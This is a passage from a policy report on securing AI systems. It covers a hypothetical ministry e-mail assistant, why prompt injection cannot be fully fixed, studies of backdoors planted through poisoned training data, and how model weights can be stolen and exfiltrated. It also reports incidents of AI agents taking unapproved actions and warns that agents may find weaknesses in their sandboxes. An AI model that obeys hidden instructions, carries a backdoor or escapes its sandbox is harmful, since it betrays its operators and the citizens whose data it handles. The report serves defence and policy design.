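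| Agents | Only the general rule on permissions | No separate rule | Two proposed overlays | An addendum |

Britain has addressed agents through separate advice. NCSC-NZ's page *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) carries joint guidance dated 1 May 2026. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the guidance comes from agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to fit agents into their existing security practice and restrict the agents' access to key data. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Britain's NCSC added interim advice in August after several incidents in which AI models took unapproved actions. The NCSC plans to replace the interim advice with formal guidance.

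### How many organisations have any AI security practice

The best British figures come from the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which covered 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. It used random sampling and was designed to represent organisations of all sizes, so it is better evidence than most surveys by security companies.

| Among those using, adopting or considering AI | Businesses | Charities |
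|---|---|---|
| Have security practices for AI risks | 24% | 27% |
| Plan them within 12 months | 38% | 37% |
| Have no plans | 31% | 28% |

The group in the table includes organisations that are only considering AI, so the result may understate the share of actual users with such practices. The group makes up 31 per cent of businesses, and the 24 per cent of it with such practices equals about 7 per cent of all businesses. Since 21 per cent of businesses already use AI tools, at most about a third of users have such practices, even if none of the businesses still considering AI do.

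The question was also broad enough to count a rule against pasting customer records into a chatbot, which does not protect against poisoned data or hidden instructions. The survey had no question about the code itself, so the results don't show whether the code has changed anything. One large travel company told the interviewers that the government needed to establish a standard framework for AI. The security code had been public for at least six months by then, though the company may have meant rules on AI in general.

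### Which kind of requirement to choose

Voluntary requirements are quick to issue and easy to correct. An agency can add a page on AI agents within months, while the EU has had to amend a law to change a date. A voluntary code also does little harm if some of its provisions turn out to be useless, which is a real possibility given how many published defences have failed. But it mostly reaches organisations that already care about security. In the survey's AI group, 31 per cent of businesses had no plans to act, so a government that needs every organisation to meet a minimum level will have to make some requirements mandatory.

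It would be a mistake to impose minimum AI security requirements on every organisation at once. Only 24 per cent of British businesses report technical controls in all five areas of Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security certificate, which includes firewalls and software updates. A shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements gains more from those controls than from an inventory of its AI assets. Binding rules make the most sense for systems that can do serious harm and for organisations that already have security staff.

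Governments also have to choose between writing separate AI requirements and adding to existing cyber rules. Australia has added to its Information Security Manual, and IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* traces the changes. Early releases had narrow controls on prompt injection and on storing models in file formats that cannot run hidden code. The December 2025 edition added controls for training data integrity, query limits, detailed permissions and output filtering. The March 2026 edition made boards or executive committees accountable for AI. With another edition in June, Australia issued three in about seven months, which is faster than legislatures can usually change laws.

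Adding AI requirements to an existing security manual also avoids duplicate rules. However, the additions are easy to miss in a long manual, and a team that builds models may never read a document written for network administrators. Britain's short, separate AI code, which refers to the general one, seems better for a country whose AI developers are mostly outside government. Where ministries are the main users, extending the manual they already follow is simpler.

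Governments can also enforce requirements as customers. Britain has required Cyber Essentials certification for some central government contracts since 2014. In the US defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress told the Department of Defense to write security requirements for AI and put them into its contracts, building on the cyber rules that contractors already follow. Contract requirements can take effect years before a law does, and governments can require evidence of compliance before they pay.

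The UK government's survey offers some support for using purchasing rules to improve security. The share of large businesses that require Cyber Essentials from their suppliers rose from 10 to 26 per cent in a year, and the share that hold it themselves rose from 21 to 35 per cent. The sample had only 155 large businesses, and the two rises need not be connected, but one small firm said it was looking into the certificate "purely because clients are asking for it". Another interview shows how purchasing rules can fail. A medium-sized company pointed out that its new customer database didn't support multi-factor authentication, but bought it anyway. A purchasing rule has to block such purchases, or at least require a named official to sign for the exception.

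Purchasing requirements affect only suppliers that want government contracts, and a small country may have little influence over an American developer. Such a country can still ask a local supplier to meet the ETSI standard for everything the supplier builds around the model. Most governments could sensibly start by making the standard a condition of public contracts, then add it to the cyber rules for critical sectors, and reserve legislation for uses where a failure could ruin someone's life.

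### A ministry's e-mail assistant

Suppose a ministry of social affairs wants an assistant that reads citizens' e-mails, finds the right case file and drafts a reply. A local supplier adapts a commercial language model for the job. Under the UK code, the supplier is a developer and the ministry is a system operator. The ministry's records department is a data custodian, and the caseworkers who use the drafts are end-users.

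At the design stage, the ministry trains its caseworkers to recognise that odd text in an e-mail may be aimed at the assistant rather than at them (principle 1). It writes down what problem the assistant solves and what could go wrong, and decides what data the assistant may read or change (principle 2). The assistant needs to read some case files to draft replies, but it doesn't need to change bank details, so the ministry doesn't give it that power. The ministry then considers who might attack the system (principle 3). A fraudster might want other people's records, and a violent former partner might want an address. The same principle covers unneeded functions, so if the model can also browse the web, the supplier should probably switch that off. Caseworkers approve every reply, and the software shows the original e-mail beside the draft to make this easy (principle 4).

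During development, the supplier and the ministry list every component, including the standing instructions given to the model, and keep a clean version they can restore (principle 5). Old letters used to adapt the model stay in the development environment (principle 6). The supplier explains in writing why it chose any poorly documented component and records changes to the standing instructions (principles 7 and 8). The ministry then runs its own tests with the supplier's help, including tests with hostile e-mails, and preferably hires outsiders to attack the assistant (principle 9).

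At deployment, principle 10 of the code requires the ministry to tell end-users how the system uses their data, but the end-users are caseworkers. Citizens who write to the ministry do not use the assistant themselves, so the ministry could comply with the principle without telling them that a model processes their e-mails, although data protection law may well require it to tell them. A drafter who copies the code should extend this duty to the people whose messages or records the system handles.

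Once the assistant is running, the ministry installs updates and logs each file the assistant opens and each reply it drafts. If the supplier moves to a new version of the model, the ministry and the supplier should both repeat the security tests, because the new version may fail in new ways (principles 11 and 12). When the ministry retires the assistant, it involves the records department in deleting the stored e-mails and settings (principle 13).

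By then the ministry has dealt with many of the most likely problems, such as an assistant with access to every file or a supplier that changes the model without telling anyone. The *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), written for this kind of buyer by Ireland's cyber agency, NCSC-IE, points to obligations under the EU's AI Act, its general cybersecurity directive (NIS2) and its data protection law. The ministry's assistant would probably not count as high-risk under the AI Act while it only drafts replies, but it probably would if it began to assess who qualifies for a benefit.

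### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

One of the e-mails may contain instructions for the assistant, hidden from the caseworker. The code requires the ministry to design the system to withstand such attacks, but no one knows how to guarantee that it will.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explains why prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database carries it out. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model, however, receives everything, for example a ministry's instructions and a citizen's e-mail, as one stretch of text and predicts what should come next. Developers can mark which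 part is data or train the model to prioritise its instructions, and both help, but the model still processes all the text in the same way. A filter for known phrases will also miss some attacks, because there are endless ways to phrase an instruction.

In a December 2025 post, the NCSC director argued that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. The Australian Signals Directorate has since said so more bluntly. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that the agency wants controls in the "harness", the ordinary software around a model that determines what the model can access and do.

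Test results support the agencies. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 12 published defences against prompt injection and against users who trick a model past its safeguards. Most of the defences had reportedly stopped almost all attacks, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Models have become harder to fool, but repeated attempts still often succeed. In tests that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a single attempt at prompt injection worked about 5 per cent of the time. Attackers succeeded in about a third of cases with ten attempts and in 63 per cent with a hundred. Newer models may do better, but the figure for a hundred attempts is the relevant one for a ministry because anyone can send it a hundred e-mails.

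OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, again put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list for language models, although *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) notes that there have been few incidents. The low number is somewhat reassuring, but it may only mean that few assistants have had access to anything worth stealing, or that victims didn't notice. David C points out that SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after databases had become part of most websites. Ministries are now connecting assistants to their files, much as websites were connected to databases.

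### Limiting the damage

The ministry may not be able to stop every hostile e-mail from influencing the model, but it can limit in advance the damage a successful one can do. The NCSC post repeats a rule from two software developers that while a model processes something from an outside party, it should have no more privileges than that party. Anyone can write to a ministry, and sender addresses are easy to fake, so while the assistant reads an e-mail, it should be able to do only what an anonymous member of the public could.

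This means the model can no longer search the case files itself. Instead, ordinary software checks who the sender is, for example through the ministry's login page, and fetches only that person's file. The safeguard works even if the hidden instructions completely control the model, because the model cannot influence which file the software fetches.

| What the assistant could do | Worst result of a hostile e-mail | Limit |
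|---|---|---|
| Summarise and draft | A misleading summary or reply | The caseworker sees the original too |
| Look up case files | Someone else's data in the draft | Ordinary software selects one file after an identity check |
| Send replies | Personal data sent to the attacker | Replies go only to the address on record, after approval |
| Connect to the internet | Data leaked to an outside server | The network blocks all connections except listed ones |
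| Change payment details | Stolen benefits | The assistant has no access to payments |

The NCSC's August advice, as Mascellino reports it, adds precautions for when these limits fail. Each agent gets its own identity and short-lived passwords or keys, so the ministry can see what it did and an attacker can't reuse its access for long. Riskier agents run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to other systems, though the NCSC warns that an agent may find weaknesses in the sandbox too. A named person is responsible for the agent and can stop it immediately. Attackers usually need several tries, so logs of failed attempts to use a tool may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

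Security limits make AI agents somewhat less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, built a design in which ordinary software tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks actions that would misuse it. Their agent completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test with this protection, compared with 84 per cent without it. A ministry should readily accept that loss if the alternative is exposing its case files.

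Human approval is a limited safeguard because a caseworker who approves 200 good drafts in a row will probably not read the next one closely. Technical limits should therefore prevent the worst outcomes, and reviewers should catch the rest. A hostile e-mail could still make the AI assistant describe a weak claim as urgent or leave out an important fact, and restricting file access would not prevent this. If such an error could cause someone to lose their benefits, a person has to read the e-mail itself before deciding.

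In *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*, Greenberg quotes the NCSC's test that an organisation should not deploy an agent whose actions it cannot understand, monitor or contain. The drafting assistant can pass this test with the limits above. A version that could also change where benefits are paid would fail, so the ministry should keep that job in conventional software.

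## Protecting the data that models are trained on

Attackers who poison training data need to succeed only once, because the poisoned data affects every copy of the model, whereas those who use hostile e-mails have to attack each AI assistant separately.

### How few documents it takes

For years, most researchers who studied poisoning assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of a model's training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). In the main runs, each model got about 20 tokens (words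 or parts of words) per parameter.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to create a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size tested, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

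| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training data | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Tokens in 250 poisoned documents | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Poisoned share of the data | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed at a constant 0.0035% | 250 | About 5,400 |

A developer cannot make poisoning harder by collecting more text, because an attacker needs a fixed number of documents, 250, rather than a fixed percentage of the training data. A larger collection also draws on more websites, which gives the attacker more places to plant those documents.

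The pattern held in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. Souly and colleagues increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and the poisoned examples worked about as well as before.

The experiment has limits. A model that produces gibberish is a nuisance, and somebody will notice. The researchers did not check whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. A different backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text. Thirteen billion parameters is also small for a frontier model, so the pattern might not hold at some larger size. The researchers also put their documents directly into the training set, which an outsider can't do.

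### What later experiments add

An outsider's text first has to get past the programs that collect and filter web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often comments left on public websites would do so. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled from a large web archive. In simulations, 72 per cent of planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those then passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives a success rate of about 0.13 per cent per page. Someone who wanted 250 documents in the data would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible only with a program. The estimate uses one public set of filters, and companies' own filters may be stricter.

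Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that praised one company over a competitor. When this text made up 0.1 per cent of the data, it raised their largest model's preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points. Ordinary training as an assistant then cut the effect to less than 3 points.

Backdoors may be harder to remove. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted one in agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The agent was meant to run a program of the attacker's choosing whenever a request contained a certain kind of ordinary-looking folder name. The team poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data, then put the models through three rounds of clean training. The danger grew with model size. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor still worked in about half of all attempts. It worked at least once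 in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the requests, compared with 13.1 per cent for the smallest model.

But 0.1 per cent of that data was about 500,000 documents. With 250 documents, the agents did not obey the attacker in any of five runs. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple backdoor, and a government shouldn't write it into a rule as a general threshold.

The finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data does not hold for every attack. *SilentCall* (2026) supports it for fine-tuning. In 161 runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, however little clean data was mixed in. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that the share mattered more for a subtler attack, which gives a model a hidden preference for a country or a person. In its tests, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked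 as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

The poisoned share of the training data also affects how much general damage a model suffers. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting ordinary clean text. The relative loss roughly followed the formula Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. Both numbers changed with model size and training length, so nobody can yet give one figure for how much damage a given share does. But the loss shrinks as the poisoned share falls, so extra clean data helps against an attacker who only wants to make a model worse.

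### The joint guidance of May 2025

Official advice on the subject is older than all of these experiments. In May 2025, six agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including the NSA and the Australian Signals Directorate, published joint guidance on securing the data behind AI systems. They recommend ten practices, from tracking where data came from to wiping old drives, and examine three areas of risk:

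- the data supply chain, meaning data and models that an organisation gets from others
- maliciously modified data, which includes poisoning
- data drift, a gradual change in the real world that leaves a model's training data out of date

Data drift has no attacker, so it belongs with AI safety, but operators still have to distinguish it from an attack. The agencies offer a rule of thumb that slow change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests tampering. This rule doesn't help detect a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

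The agencies suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. This is reasonable against general damage, but Souly and colleagues later found that it made little difference to backdoors. A ministry that copies the guidance should recommend this method only for general damage.

### What each measure stops and misses

| Measure | Stops | Misses |
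|---|---|---|
| Records of origin | Data from unknown or distrusted sources | Poison in a trusted source |
| Checksums and signatures | Changes made after signing | Poison already present at signing |
| Access control and encryption | Intruders and staff without permission | Poison that arrives with normally collected data |
| Screening before training | Crude or repetitive poison | Poison that resembles ordinary text |
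| Testing after training | Behaviour that testers think to look for | Triggers that nobody tries |
| Control over suppliers | Careless or evasive suppliers | Poison the supplier doesn't know about |

Records of origin are most useful when a developer has to find out which models trained on a tampered source. The six agencies recommend keeping these records in a signed database where people can add entries but not change old ones. Records are a weak filter for text from the open web, because nobody vouches for most pages. The agencies suggest accepting an item only if it appears on many separate sites, and advise organisations that can't check such data not to use it. Graf and colleagues propose treating readers' comments separately from a page's main text and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in.

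Some large image collections are lists of web links, and the file behind a link can change after the list is published. According to the joint guidance, buying control of enough links to poison such a collection often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. Checksums take few resources and solve this problem almost completely. If the publisher lists a checksum for every file, the person downloading the collection can discard any file that no longer matches. Digital signatures add proof of who approved a version. The agencies want a signature on every revision, and they advise developers to abort a training run if the database fails its check.

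*Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) argues that access control and encryption, which most organisations already use, are the wrong tools for preventing data poisoning. An organisation that collects a poisoned web page adds the attacker's text to its own dataset, and encryption then protects that text along with the rest. Both measures are still necessary against theft and against insiders who might alter the data later.

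Screening has the most discouraging test results. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences against a poisoning attack, and none consistently stopped it. The defences included a filter model given an exact description of how the attack worked, and another model that paraphrased every answer. Most of their datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, which is unrealistic for data collected from the web but quite possible for a fine-tuning set from a dishonest supplier. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes another attack on fine-tuning, and most of the filters tested against it detected no poisoned examples.

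Results are better for collections of captioned images. The screening method in *TraceGuard* (2026) suppressed a range of attacks across 19 test configurations and kept more of the clean data than some competing methods. The method can still remove good data from a collection that contains no poison, and an attacker who knows how it works may find a way around it. The joint guidance describes filtering web data as "a best-effort endeavor", which still seems right.

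Even imperfect screening makes an attack harder. If a filter catches 90 per cent of poisoned documents, an attacker has to get 2,500 to the filter for 250 to pass. But filters also remove clean documents. In a collection of 200 million, a filter that wrongly flags 1 per cent of the clean documents discards two million of them to catch 2,250 poisoned ones. A company training a general chatbot can probably tolerate that loss, but a hospital with a few thousand scans of a rare disease may not be able to.

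Ordinary tests after training are a poor way to find a backdoor. The largest poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, against 58.3 per cent for the clean one. Tests designed to expose hidden loyalties do better. In experiments by Draganov and colleagues, they sometimes revealed tampering, though they worked less well when the behaviour depended on a password. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before it takes them. A control that blocks unknown programs works whatever the trigger is, much like the limits that contain prompt injection.

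The joint guidance advises buyers to consider requiring suppliers to certify that a dataset or model is free of known compromised data. A supplier can honestly sign this after only a cursory check. Buyers learn more from a list of data sources, a description of the filtering, and the test results. They should also require suppliers to tell them if poisoning is discovered later. Sherman recommends a "Know Your Supplier" approach that also covers ordinary security, because a supplier with weak login checks can pass on tampered data without knowing it.

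### China's sampling thresholds

Two Chinese national standards with numerical rules on training data took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) covers generative AI services as a whole and sets a 5 per cent limit on illegal or "unhealthy" content from any one source. The agency's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) repeats that limit and adds checks on the complete training data.

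| What the provider checks | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | Random, size not fixed | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" |
| All training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| All training data, by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% free of the listed risks |

These checks would almost certainly miss a small backdoor. If a Chinese company trained the 13-billion-parameter model from the October 2025 experiment on data that included the same 250 poisoned documents, and all the documents were about the same length, a hand-checked sample of 4,000 would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of containing a poisoned one. The sample checked by software would contain about 25, but the software looks for forbidden topics, which poisoned documents need not contain. Even if the inspectors recognised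 every poisoned document they saw, the data would pass, because the hand check allows up to 160 bad items.

The thresholds make more sense for their main purpose, limiting how much forbidden content a model absorbs, because a few stray documents matter little there. The research centre CSET notes in its introduction to the translated draft of *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* that the draft's idea of safety and security includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

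One clause of the data standard recommends that providers look for poisoned data and repair or remove it, whether the attacker wants to weaken the whole model or make it fail on particular inputs. But the evaluation method marks this step as optional, so a provider can comply with the standard without doing it.

Other parts of the two standards would help against attackers, though that isn't their main aim. Providers have to record the web address of each online source, mark each batch of training data so they can trace it, and encrypt data in transit. The people who label data can't also review the labels for the same task, which makes it harder for one dishonest employee to poison a model. The Chinese rules are stricter on suppliers than the joint guidance, because a provider may not use purchased data if the seller can't give commitments and evidence about its source, quality and safety.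 Another government could copy these rules and leave out the content thresholds.

### Datasets that the state publishes

Governments also supply training data. Kenya and Canada both plan to make more data available for AI or research, and most states already publish laws, statistics, maps and weather records. The joint guidance recommends that developers use authoritative sources where possible, and official datasets are among the most authoritative. Developers would therefore probably be less likely to suspect poisoned data in an official dataset than on an unknown website.

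Much of what the agencies ask of dataset publishers applies directly to a ministry or a statistics office. It could:

- publish a checksum and a digital signature with every release, and keep a copy of them away from the download page, so that an intruder who changes a file can't easily change both
- keep old versions, with a record of who changed what
- regularly download its own files and compare them with the originals
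- keep control of old web addresses when a ministry closes or changes its name
- mark text that officials did not write, such as comments from the public
- review recent edits before releasing a copy of anything the public can edit

None of this is expensive, and a national strategy could require most of it in one action and make the statistics office or the national archive responsible. That body also needs a way to tell users about a bad release. Otherwise, developers may keep training models on a file that the ministry replaced months ago.

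Countries whose languages have little text online have an extra reason to publish signed collections of official text. Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker can more easily flood the available text in such a language. Court rulings, parliamentary debates and school materials may make up a good part of its clean text, and a signed collection would let developers verify what they use. This would help mainly against slanted claims and general damage, since adding clean text does little to weaken a backdoor.

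Digital signatures do not limit who can read a dataset. For medical records or tax data, officials first have to decide whether to release any of it, which is mostly a question of privacy.

### Security and privacy are different jobs

Privacy law governs whether an organisation may hold and use information about people, while data security concerns whether someone has stolen, altered or blocked access to data of any kind. Rainfall measurements contain nothing personal, but someone who changes them could ruin a flood forecast. A hospital might guard its scans perfectly against intruders and still break privacy law by training a model on them without permission.

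Some security and privacy measures conflict. Security specialists like records that nobody can erase, while China's data standard requires providers to delete a person's information on request, as privacy laws elsewhere often do. A provider can usually satisfy both by deleting the information and recording when it did so and who approved it. Removing names and dates from records protects the people in them but also removes details that might help an investigator trace a suspicious entry.

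Federated learning creates a similar conflict. It lets several hospitals, for example, train a shared model without pooling their patients' records. The joint guidance recommends federated learning for privacy, but because nobody can screen all the data together, each hospital has to trust the others' checks.

Keeping training data confidential depends partly on preventing tampering, because poisoned data can cause a leak. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* describes an attack in which outsiders contribute examples that later let them extract the model owner's confidential training data. The poisoned examples look like ordinary, relevant contributions, so a privacy officer who checked them only for personal details would probably approve them. A strategy that assigns "data protection" to the privacy regulator should therefore also name a body to check the data for tampering.

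## Protecting the weights of advanced models from theft

Training turns a developer's data and months of computing into one file of weights, and a thief who copies the file gets the result of that training without paying for it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model costs far less, an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

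The developer also loses control over how people use the model. It can monitor its own customers and block someone who asks for help with a weapon, but it can't do this with a copy on someone else's computers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a thief can also remove a model's built-in safeguards with fairly few training examples. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time was permanently leaked. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

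Weights are nevertheless easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and much of the training data comes from public sources. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and most people who work with the model never need to read the file.

### How long the file takes to leave

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about one terabyte. A byte has eight bits, so the time needed to send the file is:

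time in seconds = 8 × parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ speed in bits per second

| Outgoing speed | One byte per parameter | Half a byte per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days |

The last column matters because an attacker who can run programs next to the weights may be able to compress them before sending them, often with little loss of quality.

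A limit on outgoing traffic gives security staff more time to notice a theft of model weights and stop it. At 1 gigabit per second, a theft that starts at midnight is over before the day shift arrives. At 10 megabits per second, it takes more than a week. The limit need not slow down a service that only produces text. A data centre that sends its customers 50,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, would use 1.6 megabits per second, well below the 10-megabit limit. Images and video need far more bandwidth, and the developer also needs a separate, closely guarded route for moving new models between its own data centres.

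The extra time helps little if nobody is watching for a theft. RAND notes that most of the advanced hacking groups it discusses go undiscovered for years, and an intruder with a year could send out the terabyte almost 40 times at 10 megabits per second. The developer therefore needs an alarm for the total amount of data leaving, as well as a limit on its speed. A patient thief might still hide the weights in normal traffic, but at 1 per cent of the 10 megabits per second the theft would take about two and a half years, and the model would probably be out of date by then.

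The limit also has to cover all copies of the model combined. If a developer keeps the model in 20 data centres, each with its own limit of 10 megabits per second, an attacker inside all of them could take a different twentieth of the file from each and have the whole file in about 11 hours. A network limit does not stop an employee from copying the weights onto a memory card, which can hold a terabyte. It also does not prevent distillation, which copies a model's abilities through its normal answers.

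### RAND's attackers, routes and levels

Much of the vocabulary that governments and developers use to discuss the theft of model weights comes from a 2024 RAND report. RAND interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal weights, which it sorted into nine groups. It also looked for evidence that each had worked in the real world. Some are familiar, such as exploiting unpatched software and guessing passwords. Others include bribing an employee, tampering with equipment before the developer buys it, picking up the faint signals that computers give off, and breaking in with weapons. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

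RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skills. For each class and each route to stealing the weights, experts estimated on a scale from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company. Eight routes looked infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. Repeated attempts increase the risk. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success.

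The experts agreed much less about the strongest attackers than about the weaker ones. RAND warns that its estimates for states may be too low, because most state operations never become public.

RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each with the protections needed against one class of attacker. Each level also includes all the protections in the levels below it.

| Level | Should stop | Typical additions |
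|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor login, access controls, standard security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; logs of all sensitive access; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Very few people with access; software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
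| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; limits on output speed built into hardware; no personal devices nearby |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Sites cut off from outside networks; help from counterintelligence agencies |

SL2 does not protect against dishonest employees, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. At SL3, staff work with the weights only through software that lets them use the model but makes the weights hard to copy. This also helps against outsiders who have stolen an employee's password. At SL4, hardware enforces the limit on outgoing data, so an intruder who controls the software cannot simply switch it off.

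Encryption protects the weights in storage, but the chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by running the model in a part of the processor that the rest of the machine can't read. Gekker and colleagues recommend it, but doubt that it would withstand attacks by the most capable states, because it depends on dozens of components and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. They also propose a sealed hardware module that would store the weights and run the model but have no function for reading the weights out. The module is probably several years from production.

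RAND offers the levels as guidance, not as a certification standard. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the report, co-founded Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers. The levels cover only theft and copying, so a developer could reach SL4 and still train its model on poisoned data.

The techniques that make models better or cheaper to train need separate protection, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's approach to them. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival who learned a year's worth of them could do roughly three times as much with the same chips. These secrets are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and a conversation at a conference can give one away. The main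 defence is to divide information so that few people know all of it.

### Where developers stand

Companies disclose more about their planned protection than their current protection. In an undated talk published by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, the speaker said that developers' current levels were "not publicly stated anywhere". The speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4. This guess fits the timetable from Gekker and colleagues, who expect developers to be able to reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money. Their timetable implies that at least some developers had not reached SL3 by early 2026.

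AI developers' published security commitments have been modest. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reviewed some of them in 2025 and found that Google DeepMind planned only Security Level 2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass deaths. OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures or benchmarks for models that made biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. Developers revise these documents often, so both companies may have changed their plans since.

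Anthropic was more specific in May 2025, when it announced stronger protection for the weights of Claude Opus 4. The measures included requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting outgoing traffic, a limit the company justified by the size of the weights file. Its standard called for protection against organised criminals and most insiders, but Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders shortly before the announcement. The standard therefore fell somewhat short of SL3 on paper, even if the actual protection was stronger.

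Outsiders have little basis for comparing these companies' security. A developer can describe its measures in its own terms, leave out the attacker it fears most, and call its protection state of the art. A government could fix part of this by asking each developer to name the class of attacker its protection should withstand and when it expects to reach that level. Foreign spies would learn very little from the answers, since they already know which companies they can break into.

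### The European duty

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the European Commission can designate smaller models. The duty has applied since August 2025, and violations carry the same maximum fines as those for high-risk systems.

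Because "adequate" is vague, the Commission had independent experts write a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign it set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to withstand. The goal must cover at least insiders and non-state outsiders, which is close to RAND's SL3. Whether it also covers foreign intelligence services depends on which attackers the company expects.

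The code then lists measures, many of which resemble RAND's. Signatories keep a register of every device that holds the weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and limit how quickly data can leave through software that has access to them. They run background checks on people who could reach the weights and bring in outside reviewers. Signatories can replace a measure with another that serves the same purpose.

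Most of the leading American developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused. A company that has not signed must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission in another way that it does. The code therefore serves as a default definition of "adequate", which governments outside the EU could also use.

The code sensibly exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, because there is little to gain from stealing them. But the exemption depends on comparing capabilities, and a company might claim it for a model that is weaker overall but stronger at something dangerous.

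### The American offer

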